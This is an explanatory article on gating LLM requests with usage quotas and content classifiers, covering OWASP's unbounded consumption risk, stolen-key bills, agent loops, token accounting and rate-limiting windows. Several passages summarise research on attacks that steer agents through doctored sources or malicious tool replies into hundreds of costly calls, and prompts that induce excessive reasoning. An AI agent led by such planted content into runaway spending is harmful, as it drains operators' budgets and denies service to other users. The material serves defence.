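# Usage limits and content classifiers in LLM safety gates: how to set, enforce and combine them

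## What a usage limit and a content classifier each measure

A safety gate is code that decides whether a large language model (LLM) may answer a request or an AI agent may take an action. Companies that build products such as chatbots and coding assistants on LLMs put gates between their users and the model. A gate can refuse a request for two largely unrelated reasons: the requester has used up a fixed allowance, or the content looks dangerous.

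A usage limit is a hard quota, which may count requests, steps, money or tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Once an account has used up its quota, the gate refuses every further request, regardless of the wording. The gate can also refuse based on a content classifier, a model that takes in a request or an answer and returns a semantic score, usually between 0 and 1, for how risky the content seems. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the gate acts on any score at or above it.

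### The path of one request

From here on, the example is an invented coding assistant with illustrative figures. Its 10,000 accounts send a total of 500,000 requests a day at an average cost of $0.02 each, so the operator pays about $10,000 a day. A typical account sends 40 requests a day and a heavy one sends 600. About 180 heavy accounts are enough to raise the average to 50. The operator caps every account at $20 a day, which covers about 1,000 requests at the average cost. A heavy account uses about $12 a day, well below the cap.

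Suppose a developer asks the assistant why a test fails. The request then goes through six steps:

1. The gate identifies the account, from a login or from an API key, the secret string that a program sends to show whose account it is using.
2. It reads the account's counter, which stands at $3.40 for the day. At $20 the request would end here.
3. The classifier scores the text of the request. The score is 0.03, far below the threshold.
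4. The gate calls the model.
5. The classifier scores the answer too, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer.
6. The gate records what the call cost, and the counter moves to $3.42.

Real gates leave out some of these steps or put them in another order. The sample code in the security vendor Arcjet's guide, *How do I implement the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications?*, includes a screen for incoming text, a token budget for each user, and a check on the model's output before it can change a database. Arcjet subtracts an estimate of the tokens from the budget before the call and corrects it afterwards "if the gap matters", so part of step 6 moves ahead of step 4. A high score also doesn't have to lead to a refusal. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes a product from the network company Akamai that checks prompts and responses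 and lets the customer choose whether to monitor, modify or deny what it detects.

### Tokens, agents and the price of a request

The gate calculates the cost of a call from the provider's prices, which are set per token. A token is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A call usually costs the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. With invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.01 + $0.01, or the $0.02 in the example.

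A question about a failing test can use five thousand tokens because the question is only a small part of the input. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) defines the context as all the text that the model receives for one request: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the system has looked up, and the descriptions of the tools the model may use. The application typically sends all of this again with every new message, so, as *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026) points out, a slightly longer chat can require much more processing. Models that reason at length before answering add hidden tokens, and images or audio can make a request even more expensive.

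The effect can be large. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from the 2026 risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. There, the cost of one turn in an agent's session rises from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100, and no single request trips a rate limit. If the cost rose linearly, the hundred turns would cost about $25, and the invented assistant's $20 cap would stop the session at around turn 90. A cap of 1,000 requests, which looks like the same limit, would not come close to stopping it.

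Agents widen the gap between what a user sends and what the operator pays for. An agent is an LLM that calls tools and works through many steps by itself. A run is one agent task from its first model call to its last, including all tool calls and any helper agents it starts. ReversingLabs quotes Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, as saying that a single request can set off "dozens or hundreds of operations", including extended reasoning, repeated model calls, queries to outside services, code execution, and retries of failed steps. Arcjet notes that a limit at the application's entry point misses nearly all of this because it counts only the tasks users start.

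Researchers at the security company Forcepoint simulated the problem by giving a research agent a doctored source that kept suggesting further topics to look into, SC Media reports. Without a call budget or a limit on recursion (how deep a task may spawn further tasks), the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With those limits, and an automatic stop for runs that branch out too far, it made one call at $0.02. The size of the difference means little, because Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price of two cents per call, and the lookups were simulated. But the simulation does show that one request from one user can set off repeated calls when an agent follows its instructions to investigate related items.

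### A recorded amount and an estimate

The two checks share no inputs. The quota refuses a request when *u* ≥ *L*, where *u* is the account's recorded use and *L* is its limit. This decision depends only on those two numbers, so the text of the request cannot change it. The content check acts when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *s*(*x*) is the score the classifier assigns to a text *x* and *t* is the threshold. The account's recorded use is not part of this rule.

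Each check therefore misses what the other measures. A request for working malware that costs two cents will pass a usage limit if the user has quota left. Conversely, SC Media quotes a prompt, described by Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh, that tells a model to question its own reasoning "from every possible angle" before answering an ordinary question. A classifier trained on harmful content is unlikely to score this prompt highly because nothing in it is harmful, but a reasoning model may spend far more tokens on it than the question needs. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks of this kind, which induce excessive generation.

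A builder can make a classifier overlap with a usage limit by training it to recognize wasteful prompts or by giving it the account's history. This may well be worth doing, but its output is still an estimate.

A quota compares two numbers that the gate already holds. A classifier's score is an estimate of whether the text is harmful, which nobody has observed, so it can be wrong on any request. Engineers often call the quota "deterministic" and the classifier "probabilistic", though the difference has little to do with randomness, since many classifiers return the same score for the same text every time. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth makes a similar point about access rights in ReversingLabs' article, saying that an operator can make permissions deterministic even where the model is probabilistic.

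The rule behind a usage limit is deterministic, but its accuracy depends on the counter that tracks usage. If two servers both read $19.99 at the same moment, both will let a request through, and the account will end the day above its $20 limit. A counter can also lag by much more than one request. Microsoft objects to monthly budget caps for this reason in a post about TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. The caps act on a total that is known only after the run that overspent has finished. A gate that always enforces its limit, but checks it against last night's total, is fairly useless against a runaway agent.

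The classifier can make two kinds of mistakes. A false flag is a harmless request that it marks as risky, and a miss is a harmful request that it lets through. In the running example, the classifier flags 0.5% of harmless requests and misses 2% of harmful ones. If nearly all of the 500,000 daily requests are harmless, it produces about 2,500 false flags a day. The number of misses can't be calculated without knowing how many harmful requests arrive. It would be 2 a day if 100 arrive and 200 if 10,000 do. Where to set the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

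A quota measures usage, not harm, so it makes neither of these errors. When an honest developer has an unusually busy day and reaches a $20 limit, the refusal is correct under the rule. If the refusal is bad for business, the operator chose the wrong limit and can change it. Changing a classifier's threshold can't eliminate its errors, because it only trades false positives for false negatives or the reverse.

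### How OWASP treats uncontrolled use

OWASP publishes the most widely cited description of the risk that quotas address. Its publications have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan, a vendor of monitoring tools for LLM applications. Anyone who builds or judges a gate is therefore likely to encounter OWASP's terms.

OWASP calls the risk unbounded consumption and put it last of the ten risks in its 2025 list for LLM applications. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines it as an application allowing "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one use of the model to produce output. The entry covers three harms. An attacker can flood the service until other users cannot reach it, run up the victim's computing bill until the money runs out, which OWASP calls denial of wallet, or collect enough of a model's answers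 to train a copy of it. The third harm is included partly because the entry, according to Respan, goes back to the 2023 list, where denial of service and model theft were separate items.

OWASP attached fifteen countermeasures to the 2025 entry. Several are limits: a maximum input size, a quota on the number of requests each user can make in a given period, timeouts, slower processing for resource-intensive operations, and caps on queued and total actions. Others, such as watermarking outputs or keeping an inventory of models, have little to do with volume. One, training models to detect hostile queries, is closer to a content check. None of the fifteen is a cap on spending, which is odd because the entry gives denial of wallet as one of its main examples.

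The current edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, 2026, moves unbounded consumption up to sixth place. "LLM06" now means unbounded consumption, but in the 2025 list it meant excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its job needs). An audit finding therefore needs to give the year with the code.

OWASP also changed how it ranks entries. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote kept 75% of the weight and the incident record got 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgment. The incident record's 25% was still enough to move an entry by a tier where the record and the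 vote disagreed sharply.

Unbounded consumption rose to sixth place mainly because practitioners now give more weight to the exhaustion of resources and budgets, according to Help Net Security, rather than because of the new data. Its rank is therefore better evidence of how much security practitioners worry about it than of how often it happens. Incident counts would not reliably show how often it happens either. Prompt injection, in which hostile text changes a model's behavior, tops the list but would fall out of the top ten on incident counts alone, which the project leads attribute to how hard teams work to block it. Overspending is probably underreported, since a company has little reason to report a shocking bill to a vulnerability database.

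The change in what OWASP wants operators to count is more useful to a builder than the rank. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a shift of emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which an attacker can trigger very expensive computation while spending almost nothing. A limit on the number of requests is a weak defense against this, and Invicti and Eric both report that the 2026 entry no longer treats it as sufficient. The older limits remain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* still lists a quota on requests per source in a given period, and Respan lists input size limits, timeouts and throttling. The 2026 entry adds token-aware controls, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers for agents, which Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains as automatic stops that limit recursion depth and loops.

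These recommendations specify kinds of limit but leave the sizes to the operator. They also cover agents only partly. OWASP now reserves this list for models that work as a component inside an application and covers models that act on their own in a separate list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025. The entry on unbounded consumption refers to both lists, and an operator needs both for an assistant that answers questions and also runs unattended tasks.

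## Deciding which losses need a limit that ignores content

An operator who already runs a content classifier may wonder why the gate should ever refuse a request without considering what it says. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Some losses depend on how much a requester uses the model, whatever the requests say.
2. The requests that cause such a loss can look harmless one by one.
3. A classifier puts no ceiling on the total, because the number of requests it lets through grows with the number that arrive.
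4. An operator who wants a ceiling on the loss therefore needs a counter.

This argument applies only to losses that add up, and it gives no reason to switch the classifier off. For those losses it is mostly sound, though it fits some much better than others.

### Why a classifier sets no ceiling

Suppose a thief steals one customer's key to the invented coding assistant and sends 20 requests a second. At the illustrative average of $0.02 each, the requests cost $1,440 an hour. If the thief asks for ordinary code, the classifier flags 0.5% of the requests, as it does with any harmless traffic. The gate then blocks $7.20 worth of requests an hour and lets through the other $1,432.80 worth.

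Training a classifier to recognize this thief's requests would reduce the loss but not limit it. If the classifier misses only 2% of them, the cost falls to $28.80 an hour, which is still about $690 a day, and the thief can bring it back to $1,440 an hour by sending fifty times as many requests. In general, if a classifier lets through a share *p* of requests that cost *c* each, then *N* requests cost the operator about *p* × *c* × *N*. Training can lower *p*, but the thief can offset that by raising *N*. With the $20 cap, the key stops working after 50 seconds and 1,000 requests, and further requests add nothing to the bill, provided the counter started the day at zero and keeps up with the traffic.

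An operator could also suspend any account that draws 50 flags. At 20 requests a second, even a 0.5% rate of false flags produces one every ten seconds, so this rule would stop the thief after about eight minutes and $200. But the rule is still a usage limit that counts flags instead of dollars, and it is an odd one for this purpose because a more accurate classifier would raise fewer false flags and stop the thief later.

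Some losses have a ceiling even without a usage counter. A company that runs a model on its own servers pays only for those servers, however many requests arrive. But a flood of requests still causes a loss, because it slows the service for everyone else.

### Stolen keys

Real thieves can spend at this pace or faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on cases investigated by Google's threat researchers and the security firm Mandiant. In one, a thief supplied stolen keys to a service that resells access to AI models, and the service made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. The victim owed nearly $1 million. The rate was at least 17 calls a second, close to the invented thief's 20, but each call cost roughly $2 instead of two cents. At that price, a $20 cap on a key would have cut it off after about ten calls.

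Business Standard's *LLMJacking* summarizes a faster case from May 2026, described by the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling (a limit on the rate of requests) slowed the traffic. Many of the requests appeared to come from paying customers of a resale scheme. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions. This is good evidence that the requests behind a ruinous bill can each look harmless, because many were probably ordinary requests charged to the wrong account. Resold access may also attract people who want harmful answers anonymously, so a classifier would probably catch some of such traffic.

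The best-known case is much smaller. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*, citing The Register, describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. On February 11 and 12, 2026, someone used their key to run up $82,314 in charges, mostly for Google's Gemini 3 Pro models. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the bill would bankrupt the company if Google insisted on payment. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports Google's reply that customers are responsible for securing their own keys. One of the developers argued that such a jump "is not 'normal variability'" and that platforms should halt or verify charges when use becomes abnormal.

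The developer has a point. The startup usually spent about $6 a day. A daily limit of a hundred times that would rarely affect an honest user, and it would have kept the loss over the two days to $1,200.

But abnormal use is not always easy to spot. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the abilities of AI models, lost a key in March 2026 when a researcher's web application exposed it to the internet. The thieves used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $1,200 an hour. Nothing stood out to METR's staff, who were used to enormous volumes of traffic and streams of spurious rate-limit errors. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

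METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. Alerts are useful, but somebody has to read them and act. The Gemini thief spent about $1,700 an hour on average, so if an alert had arrived at bedtime and gone unread for eight hours, the startup could have lost nearly $14,000 by morning.

These cases support setting a limit, but they don't show that one in the operator's own gate would have helped. In the worked example, the thief steals a customer's key, so every request passes through the gate. The Mexican developers and METR lost keys issued by the model provider, and anyone who holds such a key can call the provider directly, without the gate counting the requests. The operator therefore also needs a limit at the provider, on the key or on the whole account.

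It also helps to know which keys can run up a bill. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a bill of about $14,000 at a family tire shop in Brazil. The shop's web page displayed its Google Maps key because Google's documentation had long told developers that such keys were not secret. According to the post, the same key later became valid for Google's paid AI service without warning.

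### An agent in a loop

This kind of loss can happen without theft. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes how an agent ran up a bill on his own account. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project. While he was traveling with a poor connection, the agent repeatedly went through the same data. OpenAI charged him $5 each time his credit ran out, on some days more than 20 times, for a total of just under $500.

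There was nothing here for a content classifier to block. Albergotti owned the account and had started the task, it concerned his own project, and the agent was doing roughly what he had asked. His prepaid credit acted as a counter, but he had set no limit on automatic top-ups, so the balance refilled whenever it ran out.

A cap of $20 a day would have cut the worst days' charges to a fifth or less. But a loop that nobody notices for two weeks could still spend $280 without exceeding the cap. A daily limit bounds only the loss per day, so somebody still has to notice when it keeps stopping the same task.

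*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 similar cases, all confirmed budget overruns in software for building agents. The largest group of mechanisms is retry loops, in which the software keeps repeating a failed step and the user is charged for every attempt. The most expensive case cost about $2,150, much less than the bills from stolen keys.

Khan's method of finding cases affects what they can prove. Khan began with projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had tags such as "ai-agent" and at least 1,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks. Khan kept the 21 that either offered a budget setting or had a report with a cost overrun in its title, then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 gave a loss, explained a mechanism or contained a maintainer's admission of the problem. The 110 are the 63 confirmed overruns,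 28 admissions by maintainers that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases.

A second rater, who had not seen the original labels, sorted the reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The two raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement). They agreed less on which of eight mechanisms had caused each problem, with a kappa of only 0.44. Khan treats that grouping as exploratory, so the prominence of retry loops is a rough finding.

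The higher figure supports the count of 63 only indirectly, because "confirmed overrun" was not one of the four classes that the raters scored. Khan separated confirmed overruns from feature requests in another grouping, and warns that the border between the two depends on convention. For example, a user who asks "Can we control this?" may be reporting a surprise bill or proposing an improvement.

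Khan acknowledges that the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because their records already contained cost problems, left out closed products such as the coding tool Cursor, and had no count of the agent runs that went well. As a check, Khan took 20 other popular projects without filtering for budget words and found candidate cases in 12 of them. But a single rater coded these projects, often from partial evidence, and a project counts as affected however rarely its runs went wrong. The catalogue does establish that overruns recur in independently written software. That is nearly enough for the argument about ceilings, because an operator who knows that honest users' agents sometimes loop can't rely on good intentions to limit spending.

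### A tool that returns costly material

Agents often call tools that other companies run, such as a document search or a weather service. A malicious tool can use its replies to run up the agent's bill, a form of denial of wallet. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured the damage in 243 executions with models from six families. The tool only had to be one that the agent was already using, and it needed no password or access to the victim's machine.

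The dollar figures cover only the 78 sessions, out of a slightly enlarged set of 256, for which the provider had a list price. The most expensive of the 69 attack sessions cost $3.40, and the most expensive of the 9 harmless ones cost $0.025. The median was about $0.72 for attack sessions and $0.014 for harmless ones. Fifty-one of the attack sessions cost more than $0.10.

Nine short sessions are too few to show reliably what harmless use costs. When the researchers later ran 24 legitimate tasks with many steps, the average cost was about $0.10, four times that of the most expensive harmless session in the first comparison. Attacks could also cost more than $3.40, because the researchers capped turns and spending in their live experiments. They calculated costs from token counts and list prices, so actual invoices could be lower where a provider discounts repeated input. The result is still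 evidence that a tool's replies alone can multiply the cost of a task, but the gap between the two observed maximums does not establish a safe threshold.

Every attack returned material that was in the correct format and plausibly on topic. Zhang and colleagues give several reasons why such material can still be ruinously expensive. A format check confirms that a reply has the expected fields, but it doesn't limit what the reply will cost to process. The reply often stays in the context, so the provider bills for it again with each later call. The model chooses its next step by what looks useful for the task, without information about the bill, so a reply that makes another step look worthwhile can keep the session going. Even if a text is acceptable, the text alone can't show whether it is worth paying to process ten more times.

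Operators need a usage limit even if the agent will eventually stop by itself. The same attack on the same model cost very different amounts between runs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators can't rely on a session ending to limit the cost.

A fixed cap can also stop legitimate work. With a cap of $0.10 a session, the agent completed only 13 of the 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the cap could rise in two steps to $0.16 as the task reached set milestones. This was a small test with one model, but its design shows how a cap can be flexible and still serve its purpose. The program running the agent checked the milestones itself, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the cap by reporting progress.

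For the same reason, a ceiling should ignore content even where the content seems relevant. Suppose the invented assistant waived its $20 cap for any request that a classifier marked as urgent. The thief would soon learn to make requests sound urgent, and the loss would again depend on the classifier's errors. A limit can safely respond to facts that the gate verifies itself, but it guarantees nothing against a requester who lies if the requester's wording can raise it.

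### Crowding out other users

Heavy use can also hurt people who don't pay for it. Help Net Security describes another case, in which an attacker routed a company's AI access into a resale operation and used up the company's quotas serving the operation's customers. Once a quota runs out, the company's own staff lose access too.

An attacker can thus turn a spending limit into an outage, and a single limit for a whole organization makes this easy. Suppose the invented assistant had only an overall budget of $15,000 a day, against normal spending of $10,000. A thief spending $1,440 an hour with one stolen key would use up the spare $5,000 in about three and a half hours. If the thief kept going, the budget would run out before the end of the day, and the assistant would refuse requests from all 10,000 accounts.

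With the cap of $20 per account, the thief can take only $20 of the shared budget before the gate stops the key. The cap confines the loss to one account, though that customer can't work until the counter resets or the operator issues a new key and restores the allowance. A content check would do little to prevent the loss, since the content of the thief's requests may be as legitimate as that of the requests they displace.

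### Copying a model through its answers

The argument is weaker for copying a model through distillation, a technique developers also use legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic says they collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Techzine reports that campaigns against Google's models sometimes exceed 100 million prompts.

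The loss depends on the amount used, because a handful of answers is nearly worthless as training data and millions are valuable. It also depends on which answers the copier collects, so content matters more here than it does for a bill. A limit per account does little to prevent the loss. Anthropic's figures for the campaign work out at about 670 exchanges per account. The invented assistant's cap allows about 1,000 requests a day, so an average account could have done all its work in one day without reaching the cap.

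The cap forces a copier to spread the work over more accounts or more days. At 1,000 requests per account per day, 16 million exchanges would take one account over 40 years, but 24,000 accounts could complete them in less than a day. The cap therefore limits the total only to the extent that the operator controls who can open an account. To find such a campaign, an operator has to connect accounts that look unremarkable individually, which is a task for detection more than for a quota.

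### The price of one dangerous answer

Critics of usage limits as a safety measure correctly object that the worst answers are cheap. The two-cent request for malware passes a usage limit, and a cap low enough to stop it would close the service to everyone. In the illustrative example, the $20 cap allows one account to make 1,000 harmful requests a day, and a classifier that misses 2% of them would let through about 20. A smaller allowance would reduce the number of attempts, but the requester may need only one to succeed.

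A cost limit does almost nothing to prevent dangerous answers. It is easy to mistake for a content safeguard because the same gate refuses requests on both cost and content grounds, and OWASP lists unbounded consumption alongside risks that do concern content.

The objection does not weaken the case for a ceiling on losses that add up, meaning those where a thousand similar requests would do far more damage than one. An API bill is an example, so the operator should count usage against a limit. If the first answer does most of the harm, as with a working recipe for a weapon, the gate has to check the content before releasing that answer. Copying a model through its answers calls for both a usage limit and a content check, because the damage depends on how many answers are given and what they contain.

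### Microsoft's turn limits on Bing chat

Operators have occasionally used usage limits to control how a model behaves, as Microsoft did with the chat feature it added to Bing in February 2023. After a week of public testing, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft thought that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

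Microsoft then capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* attributed the caps to the confusion in long sessions. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation from the model's context.

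This limit ignored content, so it applied equally to six polite questions about a recipe and six attempts to provoke the chatbot. It still made some sense, because Microsoft had found that trouble could be predicted from session length, which is easy to count. But Microsoft's explanation fits the session limit much better than the daily one. If starting a new topic clears the context, a user's fifty-first turn of the day should be no more likely to confuse the model than the first.

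Users objected, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns a session and 60 a day. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that the company also planned to raise the daily limit to 100 and stop counting ordinary searches toward it. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the product's safeguards, still listed the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift". It described classifiers for harmful content separately, so Microsoft was not using the turn limit in their place.

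Microsoft later raised the limits again, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* records an increase to 30 turns a session and 300 a day. Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft first reported problems, so the company was presumably relying on other changes by then to prevent them in long conversations.

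## Choosing what to count, for whom and over what period

Microsoft limited turns because long chats confused its model. An operator worried about cost or server overload has to count something else, and must also decide whose use to add together and when to reset the count. If any of these choices is poor, a limit that looks strict can stop very little.

### What each unit misses

| Unit | Useful against | What it misses |
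|---|---|---|
| Requests | Floods of similar requests | The size of each request |
| Input tokens | Long documents, growing conversations | Long answers, discounts on repeated input |
| Output tokens | Long answers, hidden reasoning | Large inputs |
| Money | A high bill | Whether the servers can keep up |
| Steps in a run | Loops | The cost of each step |
| Time | Runs that hang | Many calls made in parallel |
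| Simultaneous calls | Overloaded servers | Total use over a day |

Requests are the easiest thing to count, but they vary widely in size. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to one hosting platform over a year. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, the shortest would cost $0.0002 to read and the longest $0.20, though each counts as one request.

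Model providers therefore set limits in several units at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, plus a monthly spending cap. The lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. The invented assistant's average request has 5,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, so it would reach both token limits at 400 requests a minute. The request limit matters only to customers who send very short requests.

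The cost of input may not be proportional to the number of tokens, because providers can cache text they have already processed and charge less when it is sent again. Anthropic bills cached input at a fraction of the normal price and excludes it from the per-minute limit. An operator who converts tokens to dollars at a single price will overstate the cost of long conversations.

A limit on simultaneous calls protects servers from a build-up of slow calls, which a rate limit can't do. The number of calls in progress is roughly the arrival rate times the average duration, so 10 requests a second keep about 20 calls open if each takes two seconds, and 300 if each takes thirty. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes requests per second as "maximum concurrent API requests", which confuses the two measures.

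Limits on steps and time are simple backstops for agents. But Microsoft points out that a task might loop three times or 30, and that a single step can use thousands of tokens on reasoning. A time limit catches a run that hangs, but an agent that starts twenty helpers at once can use twenty times as many tokens in the same few minutes.

Money is the best single unit for controlling a bill, since prices already account for the difference between input and output. Its main weakness is that a fixed cap buys more or less usage whenever prices change. If the operator moves to a model that costs five times as much, the $20 cap will cover 200 average requests instead of 1,000, and a heavy account that sends 600 a day will reach it after a third of its usual requests.

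### Why an agent's cost grows faster than its number of calls

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of *P* tokens, each call leads to a tool result of *T* tokens, and the software keeps every result in the context. The first call reads *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, and call number *i* reads *P* + (*i* − 1)*T*. Over *N* calls, Zhang and colleagues calculate, the model reads this many input tokens:

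*N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

In a hypothetical example with a starting prompt of 1,000 tokens, 30 calls and results of 800 tokens each, the total is 378,000 tokens. If the software discarded each result, the total would be 30,000.

The second term soon dominates, so ten times the budget buys far fewer than ten times the calls. At $2 per million input tokens, and ignoring output, $2 pays for 49 calls in such a run and $20 pays for 157. A cap of 1,000 requests also costs $20 on average traffic, but it would let the run use about 400 million input tokens, which cost $800, if the model accepts inputs of 800,000 tokens.

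Actual bills usually grow less steeply because the formula omits the discount for cached input, though it also omits the model's replies, which add to the context. In controlled reruns with two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping raw tool results raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36% after that discount. Deleting the results was a poor way to save money because the agent then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. With compressed results, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

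Token use still tends to grow faster than the number of steps. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), coding agents given a plain description of a problem instead of a full specification needed 16.4% more turns and 29.7% more tokens. A step counter would register just over half of the increase in tokens.

### Response, run, account and organization

An operator can limit a single response by sending a maximum output length with each call. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested how well this protects an agent. They took 464 queries, each requiring one tool, from two benchmarks and gave them to agents built on six models. They compared an honest version of the tool with a tampered one that drew the agent into long exchanges but still let it finish the task. No response could exceed 16,384 tokens.

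In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query, spread over several responses, instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase for any model on either benchmark was about 65-fold. Two safety classifiers that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

The figure of 658 is so high largely because the baseline is tiny. The longest outputs in the study, at about 90,000 tokens, were only 95 times the normal length for that model. At a hypothetical output price of $10 per million tokens, 57,255 tokens cost $0.57, which is minor for one query, but ten thousand such queries would cost about $5,700. The experiments ran in a simulator with prepared tool results, and agents in commercial use may behave differently.

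A cap of *M* tokens per response allows up to *n* × *M* tokens over *n* responses, so an operator who wants to limit a whole run must also limit the number of responses or the total tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on a whole session contained the cost, but the attack still worked in most cases because it used as much of the allowance as it could.

A monthly cap on an API key covers too much. Microsoft argues that such a cap acts too late to stop a runaway run, and that it applies to the whole key even though the spending comes from a single run. A gateway that handles requests one by one has no record of which ones belong to the same run, especially when the run uses several keys or providers.

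A monthly cap can stop a runaway run as soon as it reaches the limit, even on the third of the month, if the gateway updates the total after every call. By then, however, the run has used up the rest of the month's allowance, and the gateway will refuse every other task on that key until the next month.

Microsoft addresses this by attaching an identifier to each run, passing it along with every call, including those made by helper agents, and counting them all on one shared counter. In 27 trials, its TokenOps system cut average spending per run from $0.068 to $0.014. The trials don't isolate the effect of a per-run budget, because TokenOps also switches to cheaper models and shortens prompts as a run approaches its cap.

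If the invented assistant capped spending at $2 per run as well as $20 per account, a developer would still have $18 for other work after one runaway task. The operator would also need a limit for the whole organization, because if all 10,000 accounts reached $20 on the same day, the bill would be $200,000, twenty times the normal amount.

Anthropic lets its customers divide an organization into workspaces with lower limits. The workspace limits may add up to more than the organization's limit, which still applies. This is sensible because teams rarely all reach peak usage at once.

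### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

A fixed window counts use between two set times, such as one midnight and the next, then resets to zero. This is easy for users to understand, but an account can spend its full allowance just before the reset and again just after. With the $20 cap, it could spend $40 within a few minutes. In *Fixed window, sliding window, or token bucket?*, atharva (2026) warns of the same doubling. The doubling hardly affects a monthly bill, since any 30-day period touches at most 31 calendar days, but it can overload a server.

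A sliding window counts use over a set period, such as 24 hours, ending when each request arrives. An exact version must store the time of every request and how much it used. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes an approximation that needs less storage, which the network company Cloudflare adopted. It keeps only the totals for the current and previous windows, and assumes that use was spread evenly across the previous one.

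Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client sent 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimated count is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5. One more request would bring it to 50.5, which exceeds the limit.

Cloudflare checked the method on 400 million requests and found that it had wrongly allowed or refused only 0.003% of them. The method may be less accurate for a daily spending cap, because people don't spread their work evenly over 24 hours. If an account with a $20 cap spends all of it between 11 p.m. and midnight, the method counts only $15 of that at 6 a.m. and allows another $5, although the account spent the full $20 within the last seven hours.

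A token bucket gives an account an allowance that refills over time. (The "tokens" here are permits, not pieces of text.) The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*, and the gate refuses any request that needs more tokens than the bucket contains. In any period of length *t*, the account can use at most *B* + *rt* tokens, because the bucket starts with at most *B* and gains at most *rt*.

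A $20 bucket that refills at $20 a day thus allows up to $40 in 24 hours, as much as the fixed window at its worst. To guarantee no more than $20 in any 24 hours, the operator could use a $5 bucket that refills at $15 a day. But a heavy user who does $12 of work in an eight-hour day would be limited to about $10. A smaller bucket gives a tighter bound but restricts people who work in bursts.

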